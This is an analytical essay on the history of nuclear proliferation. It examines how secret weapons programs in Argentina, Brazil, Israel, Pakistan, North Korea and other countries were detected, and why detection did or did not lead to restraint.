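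The CIA's *Implications of Argentina's Uranium Enrichment Capability* (1983), written two weeks later, called the announcement a surprise and said there had been no earlier indication that Argentina was seriously considering such a plant. Other evidence suggests that Washington knew a little more. TIME's *Argentina* reported that American experts had been "warily expecting" the news, and the CIA's *Argentina* (1985) dated knowledge of a "secret nuclear facility" at Pilcaniyeu to 1981. A former Argentine official recalled that the nuclear attaché at the US embassy had asked for a visit because of satellite images, and that his hosts "organized a false visit in which everything was camouflaged." If his account is true, targeted detection found the right buildings but may have failed to reveal their purpose.

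American pressure may even have led to the plant. In 1978 the United States stopped supplying enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors because Argentina would not accept safeguards on all its nuclear work. Castro Madero said Argentina had learned to enrich uranium because of this cutoff. The explanation was convenient, but INVAP, the company that built the plant, did begin experimenting with diffusion barriers that year. It bought equipment in Western Europe through dummy companies.

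Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina was trying to build a bomb. It hid the plant, refused to sign the NPT and, between 1980 and 1982, tried to make plutonium metal, the form a bomb requires. The American estimate *Argentina's Nuclear Policies in Light of the Falklands Defeat* (1982) said Argentina was determined to complete an uninspected fuel cycle "which could serve military as well as civilian purposes."

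The plant's design suggests that Argentina was not building it to make weapons. Argentina planned 1,840 enrichment stages, enough to reach 20 percent uranium-235. The CIA calculated that the plant would need about 700 more to reach weapons grade in normal operation, though operators could also have reached it by passing the same uranium through repeatedly. In 1985 the agency found no evidence that Argentina intended to build weapons, and thought the nuclear program owed more to a desire for prestige. The navy also wanted a reactor for submarines. A 1984 estimate quoted by the Wilson Center had already concluded that Argentina "does not have a program to develop or test nuclear explosives."

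*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* observes that scholars who believe Argentina sought the bomb do so to argue that American pressure stopped it. Miller and Hymans disagree about Argentina, and the technical evidence favors Hymans, who found no weapons project there. If Hymans is right, Argentina had no weapons work to reverse and was at most hedging.

Argentina's program shrank for reasons that had little to do with discovery. The military government fell after losing the Falklands War to Britain in 1982. Raúl Alfonsín, who had campaigned against nuclear weapons research, took office three weeks after Castro Madero's announcement, and the atomic energy commission soon lost much of its budget. The plant produced no enriched uranium until 1986.

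### Brazil's parallel program

From the early 1960s, some Brazilian officials wanted to keep the option of building a nuclear explosive. The head of the country's nuclear commission at that time told diplomats at the IAEA to avoid any vote that might limit Brazil's right to "a nuclear device program," according to Unredacted's *Nuclear Intelligence via Three Martinis* (2017). In 1975 Brazil agreed to buy eight power reactors and enrichment technology from West Germany, all under IAEA inspection. The armed forces, which had governed since 1964, also ran a secret "parallel program" without inspectors. The navy developed centrifuges while the army and air force pursued their own methods. The military also dug a shaft about 300 meters deep at Cachimbo, an air base in the Amazon.

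The Carnegie Endowment (2004), a research institute in Washington, called Brazil's program an effort to acquire a nuclear weapons capability. A later Carnegie article (2014) was less definite. It reported that the army and air force had pressed for peaceful nuclear explosives, which work the same way as bombs, and that civilian leaders had blocked them. Wrobel, in a thesis on the program, also acknowledged a military side but thought the main motive was to master advanced technology.

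*The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) draws on newly opened documents and a three-day group interview with officials from both countries. Spektor found that Brazil's parallel program consisted of small laboratories, which the three armed services ran separately because they were competing for money. Supporters of a bomb never prevailed. The navy, which won the most resources, argued for submarine propulsion and against weapons. But the military also dug a 300-meter shaft, which a submarine reactor doesn't need, so part of the military evidently wanted to be able to test an explosive. It had no explosive to test, since highly enriched uranium was still a distant prospect.

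The United States detected Brazil's program, though it had missed Argentina's plant. The declassified estimate *Brazil's Changing Nuclear Goals* (1985) shows close knowledge of the military's role, and the CIA's *President Sarney and Brazil's Nuclear Policy* (1986) described the work of each service. According to the Wilson Center's summary of American estimates from 1983 and 1985, Brazil's leaders were unresponsive to pressure for safeguards. The Cachimbo shaft came to light in late 1986 and early 1987, but the government denied its purpose until 1990. Detection and outside pressure had therefore not made Brazil give way.

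Fernando Collor, Brazil's first directly elected president since military rule, closed the site at Cachimbo. In September 1990 he took photographers there and threw a shovelful of cement into the shaft. The heads of the three armed services watched, "looking ill at ease," according to a New York Times report quoted by the Carnegie Endowment (2014). Earlier publicity about the shaft probably made the gesture more useful to him, but it does not explain why he wanted to bring the military's nuclear work under civilian control, as he also did with the submarine project.

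### Rivals who agreed to inspect each other

Democracy does not explain all of this, because the two countries began cooperating under military rule. *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina's and Brazil's Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980* describes cautious technical collaboration from 1974 onward. In 1979 the two military governments settled a bitter dispute over dams on the Paraná River. Brazil then helped Argentina during the Falklands War by delaying British warships that needed fuel. Before Argentina publicly announced that it could enrich uranium, its last military president, Reynaldo Bignone, informed Brazil's president by letter.

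Spektor argues that American pressure helped bring Argentina and Brazil together, though not in the way Washington intended. Both resented the restrictions that nuclear exporters imposed after India's 1974 test, and both saw cooperation as a way to resist demands that they join the NPT. If they could show that they were not racing each other to a bomb, foreign governments would have less reason to interfere.

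Argentina and Brazil did not trust each other completely. In October 1985 the Argentine foreign ministry recorded that a Brazilian military aircraft had flown over the Pilcaniyeu enrichment plant (*Overflight by Brazilian Military Plane at Pilcaniyeu Uranium Enrichment Plant*, 1985). That year a former Brazilian military minister told a newspaper that Brazil would have a bomb by 1990. Argentina also knew about the Cachimbo shaft but decided not to let it derail the talks. Argentine officials told Spektor that they had little fear of Brazil. Physics Today's *ABACC to the future* calls the countries "rivals rather than mortal enemies," which helps explain why a settlement was easier for them than it would have been for the two Koreas.

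Alfonsín proposed mutual inspections in 1985. In July 1987 he showed Pilcaniyeu to Brazil's president, José Sarney, and the following April Sarney showed him a Brazilian enrichment plant that had also been secret. The Wilson Center's *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* calls the presidents' decision to trust each other a "leap of faith." The presidents also used the visits to show their own armed forces who was in charge.

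Regular inspections began only under Collor and Carlos Menem, Alfonsín's successor. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025) traces how the system developed. Technical experts first planned for each country's nuclear commission to inspect the other's plants, but then realized that an inspector who found an anomaly could set off a direct quarrel between the governments. The presidents therefore created a separate body in 1991, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). A Brazilian safeguards expert compared it to cotton packed between two crystals. Both countries also renounced peaceful nuclear explosives, reasoning that nobody could tell them apart from bombs. That December they signed an agreement that brought in the IAEA. ABACC now conducts more than a hundred inspections a year at 75 facilities.

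Brazil and Argentina decided to hold back before monitoring began. Monitoring has probably helped the decision last, because each government can check that the other is keeping its side of the agreement. Both countries kept their enrichment plants, so either could still change its mind. Since 2004 Brazil has operated a larger plant at Resende, where it does not let inspectors see the centrifuges. Some Argentines oppose stronger IAEA inspections because these might make ABACC, the two countries' joint inspection agency, redundant, and Argentina might then lose its one chance to "peep into" the Brazilian program. Spektor concludes that the arrangement has managed the two countries' suspicions but has not ended them.

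Coercion still deserves some of the credit. In the early 1980s the US Congress considered sanctions against Argentina and Brazil, and their finance ministries came to see the nuclear programs as an obstacle to foreign investment, much as Solingen's theory would predict. Both governments were also short of money. But foreigners objected chiefly to the two countries' refusal to sign the NPT or open all their plants to inspection, which they could see without finding a secret laboratory.

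### Sweden's public debate

Sweden discussed the bomb more openly than any of these other countries. Its defense research institute began studying nuclear weapons soon after Hiroshima, and in 1954 the supreme commander, Nils Swedlund, publicly called for them. Sweden was neutral, lay close to the Soviet Union and had its own uranium. It was also developing heavy-water reactors that could have produced plutonium along with heat and electricity.

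Sweden's governing Social Democrats were divided over whether to build a bomb, and the party's women's federation led the opposition. Around 1960 the party agreed to postpone the decision and allow only "protection research," officially meant to help Sweden withstand a nuclear attack. Scientists who calculate a bomb's effects learn a good deal about how to design one, so this compromise kept them close to weapons work. Support for a bomb fell during the 1960s. Commanders realized that it would take money from aircraft and other conventional forces, and politicians came to prefer a role in disarmament talks. Sweden signed the NPT in August 1968.

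American officials could follow most of Sweden's debate over building a bomb in Swedish newspapers. From the late 1950s, US intelligence estimates named Sweden among the countries that could build one. Some of the research was secret, and Swedish journalists first showed in 1985 how close it had come to weapons design. But the government had never hidden its interest in a bomb, so a foreign power could object without first discovering the secret research.

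American policy made it easier for Sweden to abstain. In 1960 the Eisenhower administration decided not to help Sweden acquire nuclear weapons. The United States also offered enriched fuel and reactor technology for peaceful use only, which weakened the civilian case for Sweden's own heavy-water reactors. Swedish officers had some reason to expect American help against a Soviet attack, even though Sweden was neutral. Sweden might have chosen differently if the United States had been willing to sell it bombs. But the United States is not known to have threatened Sweden as it threatened Park and Chiang, and opponents of the bomb were winning the argument within Sweden. Of all the capable states that abstained, Sweden comes closest to what Rublee calls persuasion.

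### When there was nothing to discover

Some governments came under heavy pressure over nuclear ambitions or weapons that were already public knowledge. West Germany is the most important example. In 1954 Chancellor Konrad Adenauer promised not to make nuclear weapons on West German soil, which did not rule out getting them another way. For the next fifteen years West Germany and its allies argued about whether it should share control of NATO's nuclear weapons and, later, whether it should sign the NPT. It signed in November 1969.

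Gerzhoy (2015), in *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, concludes that American protection was not enough to keep West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, and that the United States also had to threaten to abandon it militarily. This challenges the version of the security model in which an ally gives up the bomb because it feels safe. It also conflicts with Miller's list of countries that never pursued a bomb, which includes West Germany. The disagreement is partly about what counts as pursuit, since West Germany sought access to nuclear weapons without building a program like South Korea's.

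In one secret part of the German effort, West Germany negotiated with France and Italy in 1957 and 1958 over joint work on nuclear weapons. The project ended because Charles de Gaulle withdrew France from it after returning to power. Gerzhoy's case therefore supports the claim that coercion produced restraint, but does not show that restraint depended on intelligence.

The same is true of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, which inherited Soviet nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991. The United States had been counting the long-range missiles for years as part of arms control with Moscow. Russia kept the launch codes, so none of the three could readily have fired the missiles, though Ukraine had engineers and factories that might eventually have made this possible. In May 1992 all three promised to join the NPT.

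Belarus and Kazakhstan followed through fairly quickly, but Ukraine's parliament held out for compensation and security guarantees. In January 1994 Ukraine agreed to send its warheads to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American aid and promises to respect its borders, which the United States, Britain and Russia put in writing that December. The last warheads left in 1996. The terms of the deal fit Sagan's judgment that economic pressure was critical, since Ukraine badly needed the money and fuel. Russia broke its promise by seizing Crimea in 2014, which gave later governments another reason to doubt such assurances.

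The one important discovery in these three countries came in 1993, when Kazakhstan voluntarily told American diplomats about roughly 600 kilograms of highly enriched uranium at a metal plant. An American team flew the uranium to Tennessee the following year.

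## Why were some programs detected but not stopped?

Detection alone was not enough to produce restraint. The United States learned of suspicious nuclear work in Israel, Pakistan and North Korea years before any of them had a bomb, but all three built one. In South Korea and Taiwan, similar discoveries led to pressure that stopped the programs.

A two-year project called "Speaking Truth to Nonproliferation" tried to find out what was needed besides detection. Sokolski, a former Pentagon official, drew on more than fifty policymakers, intelligence officers and academics, and reported the results in 2019. Historians used open sources to write accounts of eight cases: nuclear programs in India, Pakistan, Israel, Taiwan, South Korea and Libya, and rocket projects in Argentina and South Africa. Former officials who had worked on the cases then criticized the accounts, and private interviews filled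 some of the gaps.

Sokolski concluded that when governments fail to act effectively against a program, "it is rarely due to a lack of timely intelligence." At least half the time, policymakers who had good, repeated warnings played them down or ignored them. Some valued another aim more, and others saw no attractive way to apply pressure. Intelligence officers seldom pushed policymakers, because they wanted to stay out of policy and protect their sources.

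This finding warrants caution. Some participants had spent their careers in intelligence and had an interest in placing the blame elsewhere. Most of the case histories were still under security review when Sokolski wrote, so outsiders could not check them. Sokolski also dates the evidence against South Korea to the late 1970s and partly credits a 1978 law for the quick American response, but Park had already canceled the French plant in January 1976. Sokolski writes that the White House acted on "the very first indications" from Taiwan, but the State Department had declined to block a reactor sale there in 1967.

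Even after detecting a nuclear program, foreign governments could still fail to reverse it because they did not believe the intelligence, gave other goals priority, or lacked leverage over the country. The reason differed from country to country.

### Israel: doubt, then a decision not to press

In October 1957 France secretly agreed to help Israel build a large reactor at Dimona, in the Negev desert. The project included an underground plant to separate plutonium. *The U.S. Discovery of Israel's Secret Nuclear Project* (Cohen and Burr, 2015) describes the clues American officials missed. In April 1958 the head of Israel's atomic energy commission told an American diplomat about plans for an "experimental" reactor. Analysts assumed he meant a small one the United States was supplying. In June 1959 Norway told an American official that it was selling Israel heavy water, but the memorandum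 reporting this got lost in the bureaucracy, and senior officials did not see it until December 1960. The embassy first heard of the French project in July 1960, from an employee of an American reactor company.

Cohen and Burr argue that if the United States had found Dimona a year or two earlier, pressure on France and Norway might have ended the project. This is speculation, but it fits what happened in South Korea, where the French sale collapsed before the plant was built. Other countries' intelligence services did no better. According to the Wilson Center's *Desert Mystery*, West German intelligence still had no proof of an Israeli bomb in 1985.

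An American estimate of December 8, 1960, said that making plutonium for weapons was "at least one major purpose" of Dimona. President Eisenhower had only weeks left in office, and his administration chose to ask questions and avoid confrontation. It considered withholding economic aid but apparently never withheld any.

In 1963, President Kennedy forced Israel to accept regular visits to Dimona by American scientists. They made eight visits between 1961 and 1969. Cohen and Burr (2025), in *How Israel Deceived the U.S. and Built the Bomb*, use newly declassified reports to show that Dimona's staff spent weeks preparing for each one. The staff hid the six-story underground separation plant, disguised other equipment, and presented the site as a training center for a future nuclear power industry. Israel finished the plant by 1965, began producing weapons-grade plutonium by 1966, and assembled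 two or three devices just before the war of June 1967. The visiting scientists reported no sign of weapons work in 1965, 1966, or 1967.

Some American officials had better information. A joint intelligence committee reported on December 2, 1960, that the project included a separation plant, but later estimates omitted this finding for unknown reasons. In March 1967 the State Department's intelligence chief passed on a report from sources in Tel Aviv that Israel had finished the plant or was about to, and could assemble a bomb within six to eight weeks. He doubted the claim about the bomb. The scientists who visited that April wrote that no such plant was "in existence or under construction."

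In Israel's case, the first failure was therefore that Washington did not believe the evidence of a weapons program, partly because the inspections had falsely reassured it. This weakens Sokolski's account, which treats Israel as the clearest example of good intelligence being ignored. That is a fair description of 1969 but not of the years when Israel was building the bomb.

By early 1969 most senior American officials thought that Israel had a bomb or soon would, and many wanted to act. The United States had agreed to sell Israel Phantom fighter jets but had not yet delivered them. On July 14 Deputy Secretary of Defense David Packard warned that failing to press Israel "would involve us in a conspiracy" with it. Kissinger suggested in *Memorandum from Henry Kissinger to President Nixon, 'Israeli Nuclear Program'* (1969) that the one achievable aim might be to persuade the Israelis to "keep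 what they have secret." It is unclear whether Nixon received the memorandum, but he refused to threaten to withhold the jets. Burr and Cohen (2014) write that this left the United States with "no leverage whatsoever."

Nixon met Prime Minister Golda Meir alone on September 26, and no record of what they agreed has surfaced. Later documents suggest that she promised not to test or announce a bomb and that he stopped pressing her, according to the National Security Archive's *Israel Crosses the Threshold* (2006). The following February Israel told Kissinger it would not sign the NPT, and the White House ended the visits to Dimona. The scientists on the last visit had complained that their own government would not support a real inspection. In 1975 the State Department refused to tell Congress that it was certain Israel had the bomb.

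By 1969, Nixon had leverage over Israel but chose not to use it because stopping its nuclear program was not a high enough priority. Pressure might have achieved little by then, since Israel had already assembled its first devices.

Sokolski makes two further claims about Israel that remain in dispute. He says American intelligence had considerable evidence that Israelis stole 100 to 300 pounds of weapons-grade uranium from a Pennsylvania plant. Kissinger told Nixon in 1969 that the evidence for such a theft was "circumstantial," and JTA, a Jewish news agency, notes that most accounts name France as the original source of Israel's fissile material. Sokolski also says Israel tested a nuclear device in violation of a treaty it had signed, but Israel has never acknowledged a test. The case that Washington knew about Israel's bomb and tolerated it does not depend on either claim.

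### Pakistan: a more urgent war

American intelligence followed Pakistan's program much more closely. By 1979 it had found that Pakistan was acquiring enrichment technology, and President Carter cut off economic aid. That December the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and Pakistan became the main route for American support to the Afghan resistance. The Reagan administration then gave Pakistan $3.2 billion in security and development aid over six years.

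In July 1982 Reagan sent Vernon Walters, a former deputy director of the CIA, to tell Pakistan's military ruler, Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, that Washington had "incontrovertible intelligence" about Pakistan's secret nuclear purchases, according to the Wilson Center's *New Documents Spotlight Reagan-era Tensions over Pakistani Nuclear Program*. Walters thought Zia might be "the most superb and patriotic liar I have ever met." According to the National Security Archive, Reagan then set limits that barred Pakistan from assembling or testing a device, passing on the technology, violating safeguards, or reprocessing fuel outside them. The limits did not cover enrichment, Pakistan's main route to a bomb.

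Even these limits were hard to enforce. Burr (2015), in *The United States and the Pakistani Bomb, 1984-1985*, describes the US trial of Nazir Vaid, a Pakistani charged with nuclear smuggling. An American arms control official said the State Department might have influenced the outcome for fear of upsetting Pakistan. In July 1987 American authorities arrested another Pakistani, Arshed Pervez, on similar charges. Kenneth Adelman, the head of the arms control agency, wanted to cut aid and warned that doing nothing would look like "business as usual" (National Security Archive, 2013). After a court convicted the smugglers, Reagan invoked a law that cut off aid for such offenses and then immediately waived it, Dawn reports.

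American officials had serious arguments against cutting off Pakistan. CIA analysts thought that if Washington cut aid, Zia would reduce his help to the Afghan resistance and speed up the weapons work, according to NDTV's *To Maintain Ties During Afghan War, US Ignored Pakistan's Nuclear Smuggling*. An American policy paper quoted in Dawn's *Afghan war helped Pakistan keep nuclear option* warned that ending the relationship would convince Pakistan that it had "nothing further to lose" by building a bomb. But the United States ended its aid in 1990, soon after Soviet troops had left Afghanistan. Washington already knew about Pakistan's program before then, but it now needed Pakistan less.

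In the 1980s, some detected programs continued because stopping them was too low a priority for the United States. *Keeping the Bombs in the Basement* (Rabinowitz and Miller 2015) disputes the common view that the United States did little. It argues that Washington tried to stop Israel, Pakistan and South Africa and, after failing, tried to prevent tests and further weapons work. Pakistan did not test until 1998, after India had done so, and Israel has never openly tested. Detection may have helped Washington obtain this limited restraint, but it did not keep either country from getting the bomb.

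### India: little to threaten

India used American heavy water to make the plutonium for its 1974 test. The State Department denied this until Congress found out otherwise. Detection was incomplete, since Cohen and Burr count the failures to anticipate India's 1974 and 1998 tests as intelligence failures. But India's refusal to join the NPT was public, and Sokolski lists India among the countries where policymakers decided, once the program was well under way, that they lacked strong leverage.

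After 1974 the United States organized other exporters to restrict nuclear sales. A 1978 law then led it to end its own nuclear cooperation with India, according to the Arms Control Association's *Israel, India, and Pakistan*. These measures made it harder for other countries to buy what India had bought. But the United States had little leverage over India itself, which already had the technology it needed and did not rely on a patron's troops for protection.

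### North Korea: caught by inspectors

North Korea planned for isolation, building a reactor at Yongbyon that ran on natural uranium and needed no heavy water, so foreign suppliers had little to withhold. It joined the NPT in 1985 in exchange for a Soviet promise of power reactors but did not accept full safeguards until 1992. By then, Russia had threatened to stop selling it arms, oil and nuclear fuel, and the United States had announced the withdrawal of its nuclear weapons from South Korea.

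North Korea had declared that it separated about 90 grams of plutonium, all in 1990. IAEA inspectors visited six times between May 1992 and February 1993 and took samples from the equipment and waste. Separated plutonium slowly produces americium, so the ratio between the two shows when the plutonium was separated. *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (Peh and Park, 2026) reports that the samples showed three rounds of separation between 1989 and 1991. Agency officials estimated the total at 7 to 14 kilograms, enough for one or two bombs.

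The inspectors asked to see two waste sites that could have settled the matter. North Korea refused, and in March 1993 it announced that it would leave the NPT. The IAEA reported North Korea to the UN Security Council in April. China opposed sanctions because it feared that North Korea would collapse and send refugees across the border, according to *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds*. President Clinton's advisers considered bombing Yongbyon but judged that a war would probably be too destructive.

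Former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang in June 1994 and reached the outline of a deal. Under the Agreed Framework, signed that October, North Korea froze its plutonium facilities, and the United States promised fuel oil, help obtaining two power reactors, and steps toward normal relations. The freeze lasted eight years, but the United States delivered the oil late, fell behind on the reactors and lifted few sanctions. North Korea began secretly acquiring enrichment equipment. Inspectors could not find it because the agreement confined them to the frozen sites, but American intelligence noticed the purchases. The deal broke down after Washington accused North Korea of enrichment in October 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors, withdrew from the NPT in January 2003, and tested a bomb in 2006.

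The United States lacked the leverage to stop North Korea's nuclear program. It believed the evidence and took it seriously enough to consider war. China could hurt North Korea far more at far less risk, but was unwilling to do so.

### Can a treaty succeed by catching cheats?

Peh and Park argue that the NPT worked in North Korea. Neither the treaty nor the IAEA can punish anyone, so Peh and Park think it fairer to judge both by whether they expose violations than by whether a determined government gets the bomb. IAEA inspectors caught North Korea in a false declaration, and the Security Council based its demand for compliance on their findings instead of on American intelligence, which other governments might have distrusted. The findings also gave the United States grounds to negotiate, and the resulting freeze delayed the program.

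Fred Iklé, who later headed the American arms control agency, argued in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) that the risk of detection will not deter a government unless it expects the consequences to outweigh its gains. In a 1961 article, he added that "detecting violations is not enough," and that an injured government may leave a violation unpunished to protect policies it cares about more. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question* (Roberts 2001) found that the problem remained, partly because a violation that threatens one region often matters little to governments elsewhere.

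Peh and Park concede that enforcement failed. Their measure is a poor test of whether detection produces restraint, though it is a reasonable way to judge inspectors, who should not be blamed for China's position on sanctions. By that measure, a treaty would succeed even if every member broke it, as long as the inspectors caught them all. The eight-year freeze is better evidence because North Korea stopped separating plutonium, although the United States had to pay for this and the freeze did not last.

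### What South Korea and Taiwan had in common

| Country | Work when Washington learned of it | What Washington could withhold | Rival American aims |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | No plant yet for separating plutonium | Troops, loans, reactor fuel | Reassuring a nervous ally |
| Taiwan | Early plans in 1966; a secret plant in the 1980s | Arms, reactor fuel | Few; ties with Beijing favored pressure |
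| Israel | French reactor under construction in 1960 | Economic aid, later Phantom jets | Good relations with Israel |
| Pakistan | Enrichment technology arriving by 1979 | Aid and arms | The Afghan war, until 1989 |
| North Korea | Reactor under construction in 1982 | Very little | Avoiding a war in Korea |

South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on the United States and had no other country to replace it. Israel had French help when it built Dimona, and North Korea had China. According to HCSS, a Dutch research institute, Alexander Lanoszka's book *Atomic Assurance* argues that American coercion mattered less than scholars assume, and that an ally's economic or technological reliance did more to halt a program.

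Early discovery helped mainly when the state still needed something from abroad, as South Korea did. Washington learned of the Dimona reactor about seven years before Israel assembled a device, and it saw the Yongbyon reactor long before North Korea had a bomb. It had time to act in both cases, but that did not guarantee that it would act or that pressure would work. In contrast, the United States stopped Taiwan's program when Taiwan was already close to a bomb.

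Competing goals best explain why Washington treated its friends so differently. The Wilson Center's *Defending Frenemies* summarizes a book in which Jeffrey Taliaferro compares Israel, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan. He argues that every administration from Kennedy to George H. W. Bush put containing Soviet influence first. That priority favored patience with Pakistan but pressure on Taiwan, because a Taiwanese bomb would have endangered the new relationship with Beijing.

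*Liberal Norms or Coercive Counterproliferation* (2025) instead examines whether liberal states are reluctant to coerce one another, and notes that the United States accommodated Israel and India. South Korea and Taiwan were dictatorships when Washington pressed them, which fits this explanation. But Pakistan under Zia was also a dictatorship, and Washington accommodated it for most of a decade. In *Nuclear Alliance Restraint*, Lee and Alexandrova (2025) studied fourteen attempts to restrain allies and found that the attempts succeeded when there were two superpowers and the ally was far from its patron. Israel met both conditions in the 1960s but still built the bomb. Lee and Alexandrova also recommend offering inducements early, which seems sound because they can give a state something to lose.

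When Carter cut aid to Pakistan in 1979, the country had relatively little to lose. Reagan's much larger package gave Washington more leverage, but the aid was partly payment for help in Afghanistan, so threatening to cut it would have put that help at risk. By the time Washington was willing to cut the aid in 1990, Pakistan's nuclear program was too far along for the loss to stop it.

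## How were secret programs found, and how many were missed?

The United States learned of secret nuclear work in South Korea, Taiwan, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea before any of them could have had a bomb. These cases may overstate how dependable detection is, because historians can compare only the programs that someone found. Other programs became known late, by luck, or because the government admitted to them.

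### What each kind of source can show

A country that wants to buy a reactor or a reprocessing plant has to approach a seller, and the seller's government usually knows about the talks. American diplomats learned from such governments much of what South Korea and Taiwan were planning. The warning comes early, because negotiations begin years before a plant can run. But suppliers know nothing about equipment that a country builds for itself, and a buyer can hide behind dummy companies, as Argentina did.

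Even good information about purchases may not show how far a program has got. Alexander Bollfrass compared how American, British, and East and West German intelligence tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. In a summary for Good Authority, a political science website, he reported that the agencies were typically less accurate about programs that relied on imports. British and American intelligence were watching A. Q. Khan while he was still only importing equipment, but they underestimated Pakistan's progress.

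Inspectors can measure nuclear material and sample walls for tiny particles, which can show whether workers enriched uranium or separated plutonium there. According to the National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials*, a 2005 review of ways to find hidden weapons and material, sampling works best at sites that inspectors already know about or suspect. Plutonium separation is the easiest activity to detect from a distance by sampling because it releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that is very hard to trap. A 1999 IAEA study estimated that in stable weather an air sampler could pick up the gas from a small plant more than 100 kilometers away. Centrifuge plants, which enrich uranium, may release almost nothing to sample.

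Inspections also help intelligence agencies. Bollfrass found that intelligence estimates tended to be better where inspections were stricter. Even inspectors who only check the accounts of declared plants make secret work harder to hide. *Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* describes how British intelligence followed inspection results from individual Indian plants after India's 1974 test, and how the United States gave the IAEA leads about Argentina.

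The National Academies call human sources the surest way to find a hidden store of weapons or material. Human sources are even more useful for finding secret production, which takes more people. South Africa's weapons program reportedly employed about 1,000 people, though never more than 300 at once, and any of them could have exposed it. But an agency can't count on recruiting the right person in time. The CIA first phoned Chang Hsien-yi, the scientist who exposed Taiwan's secret plant, about ten years before he agreed to talk.

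Satellite images are good for finding large, distinctive structures. A reactor that made enough plutonium for about ten bombs a year would give off some 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, which infrared sensors in space can detect. A centrifuge plant that made enough uranium for the same number of bombs would cover about 10,000 square meters and use only 300 kilowatts of power, similar to many large commercial buildings.

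Recorded conversations can tie particular people to a program, as the recording of Khan did in Libya. Agencies rarely publish intercepts, so it is hard to judge how much intercepts have contributed overall. Access to messages also doesn't guarantee useful knowledge. West Germany could in theory read Argentina's naval and diplomatic communications, but its intelligence service missed Argentina's enrichment plant.

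Leaders sometimes reveal their aims themselves, as Park did by talking to journalists. Refusing to sign a treaty can also be informative. India's and Argentina's refusal to join the NPT kept intelligence agencies interested in both. But analysts may discount even a plain statement. India said openly that an underground explosion for peaceful purposes would break none of its agreements, yet American and West German analysts assumed that it would not use material from foreign-supplied reactors for an explosion. British analysts thought it might, but cut that judgment from the version of their assessment that they shared with allies. India used material from such a reactor in its 1974 explosion.

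| Source | Where it revealed important work | Where it fell short |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier governments and trade | South Korea; Taiwan in the 1970s; Pakistan | Argentina |
| Inspectors and visiting experts | Taiwan in 1976–77; North Korea in 1992–93 | Israel; Iraq before 1991 |
| Insiders | Taiwan in the 1980s; Libya | South Africa |
| Satellite images | South Africa's test site; Natanz in Iran | Argentina; Syria |
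| Recorded conversations | Libya | Argentina |
| Leaders' statements | South Korea | India in 1974 |

### Targeted detection and mass surveillance

Nearly all of these discoveries came from targeted detection. Making fissile material takes equipment that few firms sell and skills that few people have. It also takes about 40 to 80 tons of uranium a year for ten bombs' worth of material, by the National Academies' estimate. An agency that tracks the equipment, experts and uranium can find a program without monitoring everyone in the country. As far as the released record shows, none of the discoveries in South Korea or Taiwan depended on mass surveillance.

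This method works only if the agency knows which choke points to watch. A country that takes an unexpected route may get past them.

### How accurate were the estimates?

An agency also has to decide which countries to watch, and the American record on that is fairly good. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (Miller 2021) checked close to 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether particular countries would seek nuclear weapons. Close to 80 percent were correct, meaning that analysts gave better than even odds to something that then happened within the stated period, or worse than even odds to something that did not.

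The share of assessments that were correct rose from 39 percent in 1957 to 56 percent in 1958 and 92 percent in 1960. Most of the early mistakes were false alarms. Analysts repeatedly expected countries such as Belgium, Canada, Italy and Japan to seek a bomb.

Miller concludes that the analysts learned from these failures. Better technology, such as the Corona spy satellites that the United States introduced in mid-1959, is a less likely explanation for the improvement. According to the study's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”*, Corona's nuclear targets were mainly in China, India, Israel, Taiwan and North Korea, while the estimates that improved were about Japan and American allies in Europe. Photographs also revealed little about what a government wanted, so analysts with pictures of India's nuclear plants still could not tell whether India would build a bomb.

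Miller set aside about a fifth of all assessments because they used words such as "could" or "might." Such assessments were slightly more common in the 1950s than in the 1960s, so the analysts did not improve their score by becoming vaguer.

Bollfrass gives even more favorable figures in Good Authority, where he calculates that American and British estimates were correct well over 90 percent of the time, while continental European agencies got half of theirs wrong. Since the 1960s, the agencies have underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they have overestimated it.

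*Separating Isotope Facts from Fallacies* compares intelligence on India and Argentina more closely and helps explain where the errors came from. American, British and West German analysts usually described existing plants and materials accurately. West Germany could gather far less intelligence than the other two, but it knew a good deal about Argentina's plants because German companies had helped build them. All three had much more trouble predicting what a government would do with its plants, and extra intelligence about its intentions did not reliably help.

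In 1969, British intelligence promised ministers at least six months' warning of an Indian nuclear test, unless India wanted only to show it could set off a device. No warning came before the 1974 explosion. An American review of the failure to foresee it found that the people collecting intelligence on India had generally assumed that someone else was responsible for getting hard evidence.

### Why good forecasts can miss hidden sites

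Analysts can judge a country's intentions correctly and still miss most of what it has hidden. They could be right that Argentina was not building a bomb even if they did not know about its enrichment plant. Nine of the eleven testable assessments of Israel in Miller's study were correct, yet American scientists visited Dimona for years without finding its underground plutonium plant. Officials need to know about a particular building, purchase or person before they can confront a government, as American officials did in Taiwan in 1988.

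High scores also come partly from easy cases. Miller's 2021 study includes forecasts about Denmark, Portugal and Bulgaria, where a bomb was never very likely. Countries that had weapons programs are a harder test.

Miller had used such a test in the 2017 study of nuclear energy programs, drawing on declassified American assessments that Alexander Montgomery and Adam Mount had collected for a 2014 article on misestimation. They had sorted the assessments by whether analysts overestimated, underestimated or correctly judged a weapons program's progress. Miller kept sixty of the assessments, covering fifteen countries pursuing the bomb. An early version of Montgomery and Mount's article, *Misunderestimation* (2006), described the American record as uneven.

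When a country had a power reactor running or under construction, analysts underestimated its weapons program in 14.8 percent of assessments, compared with 51.5 percent when it had none. They overestimated the program in 48.1 percent of assessments when there was a reactor and 15.2 percent when there wasn't. In both groups, they were right only about a third of the time.

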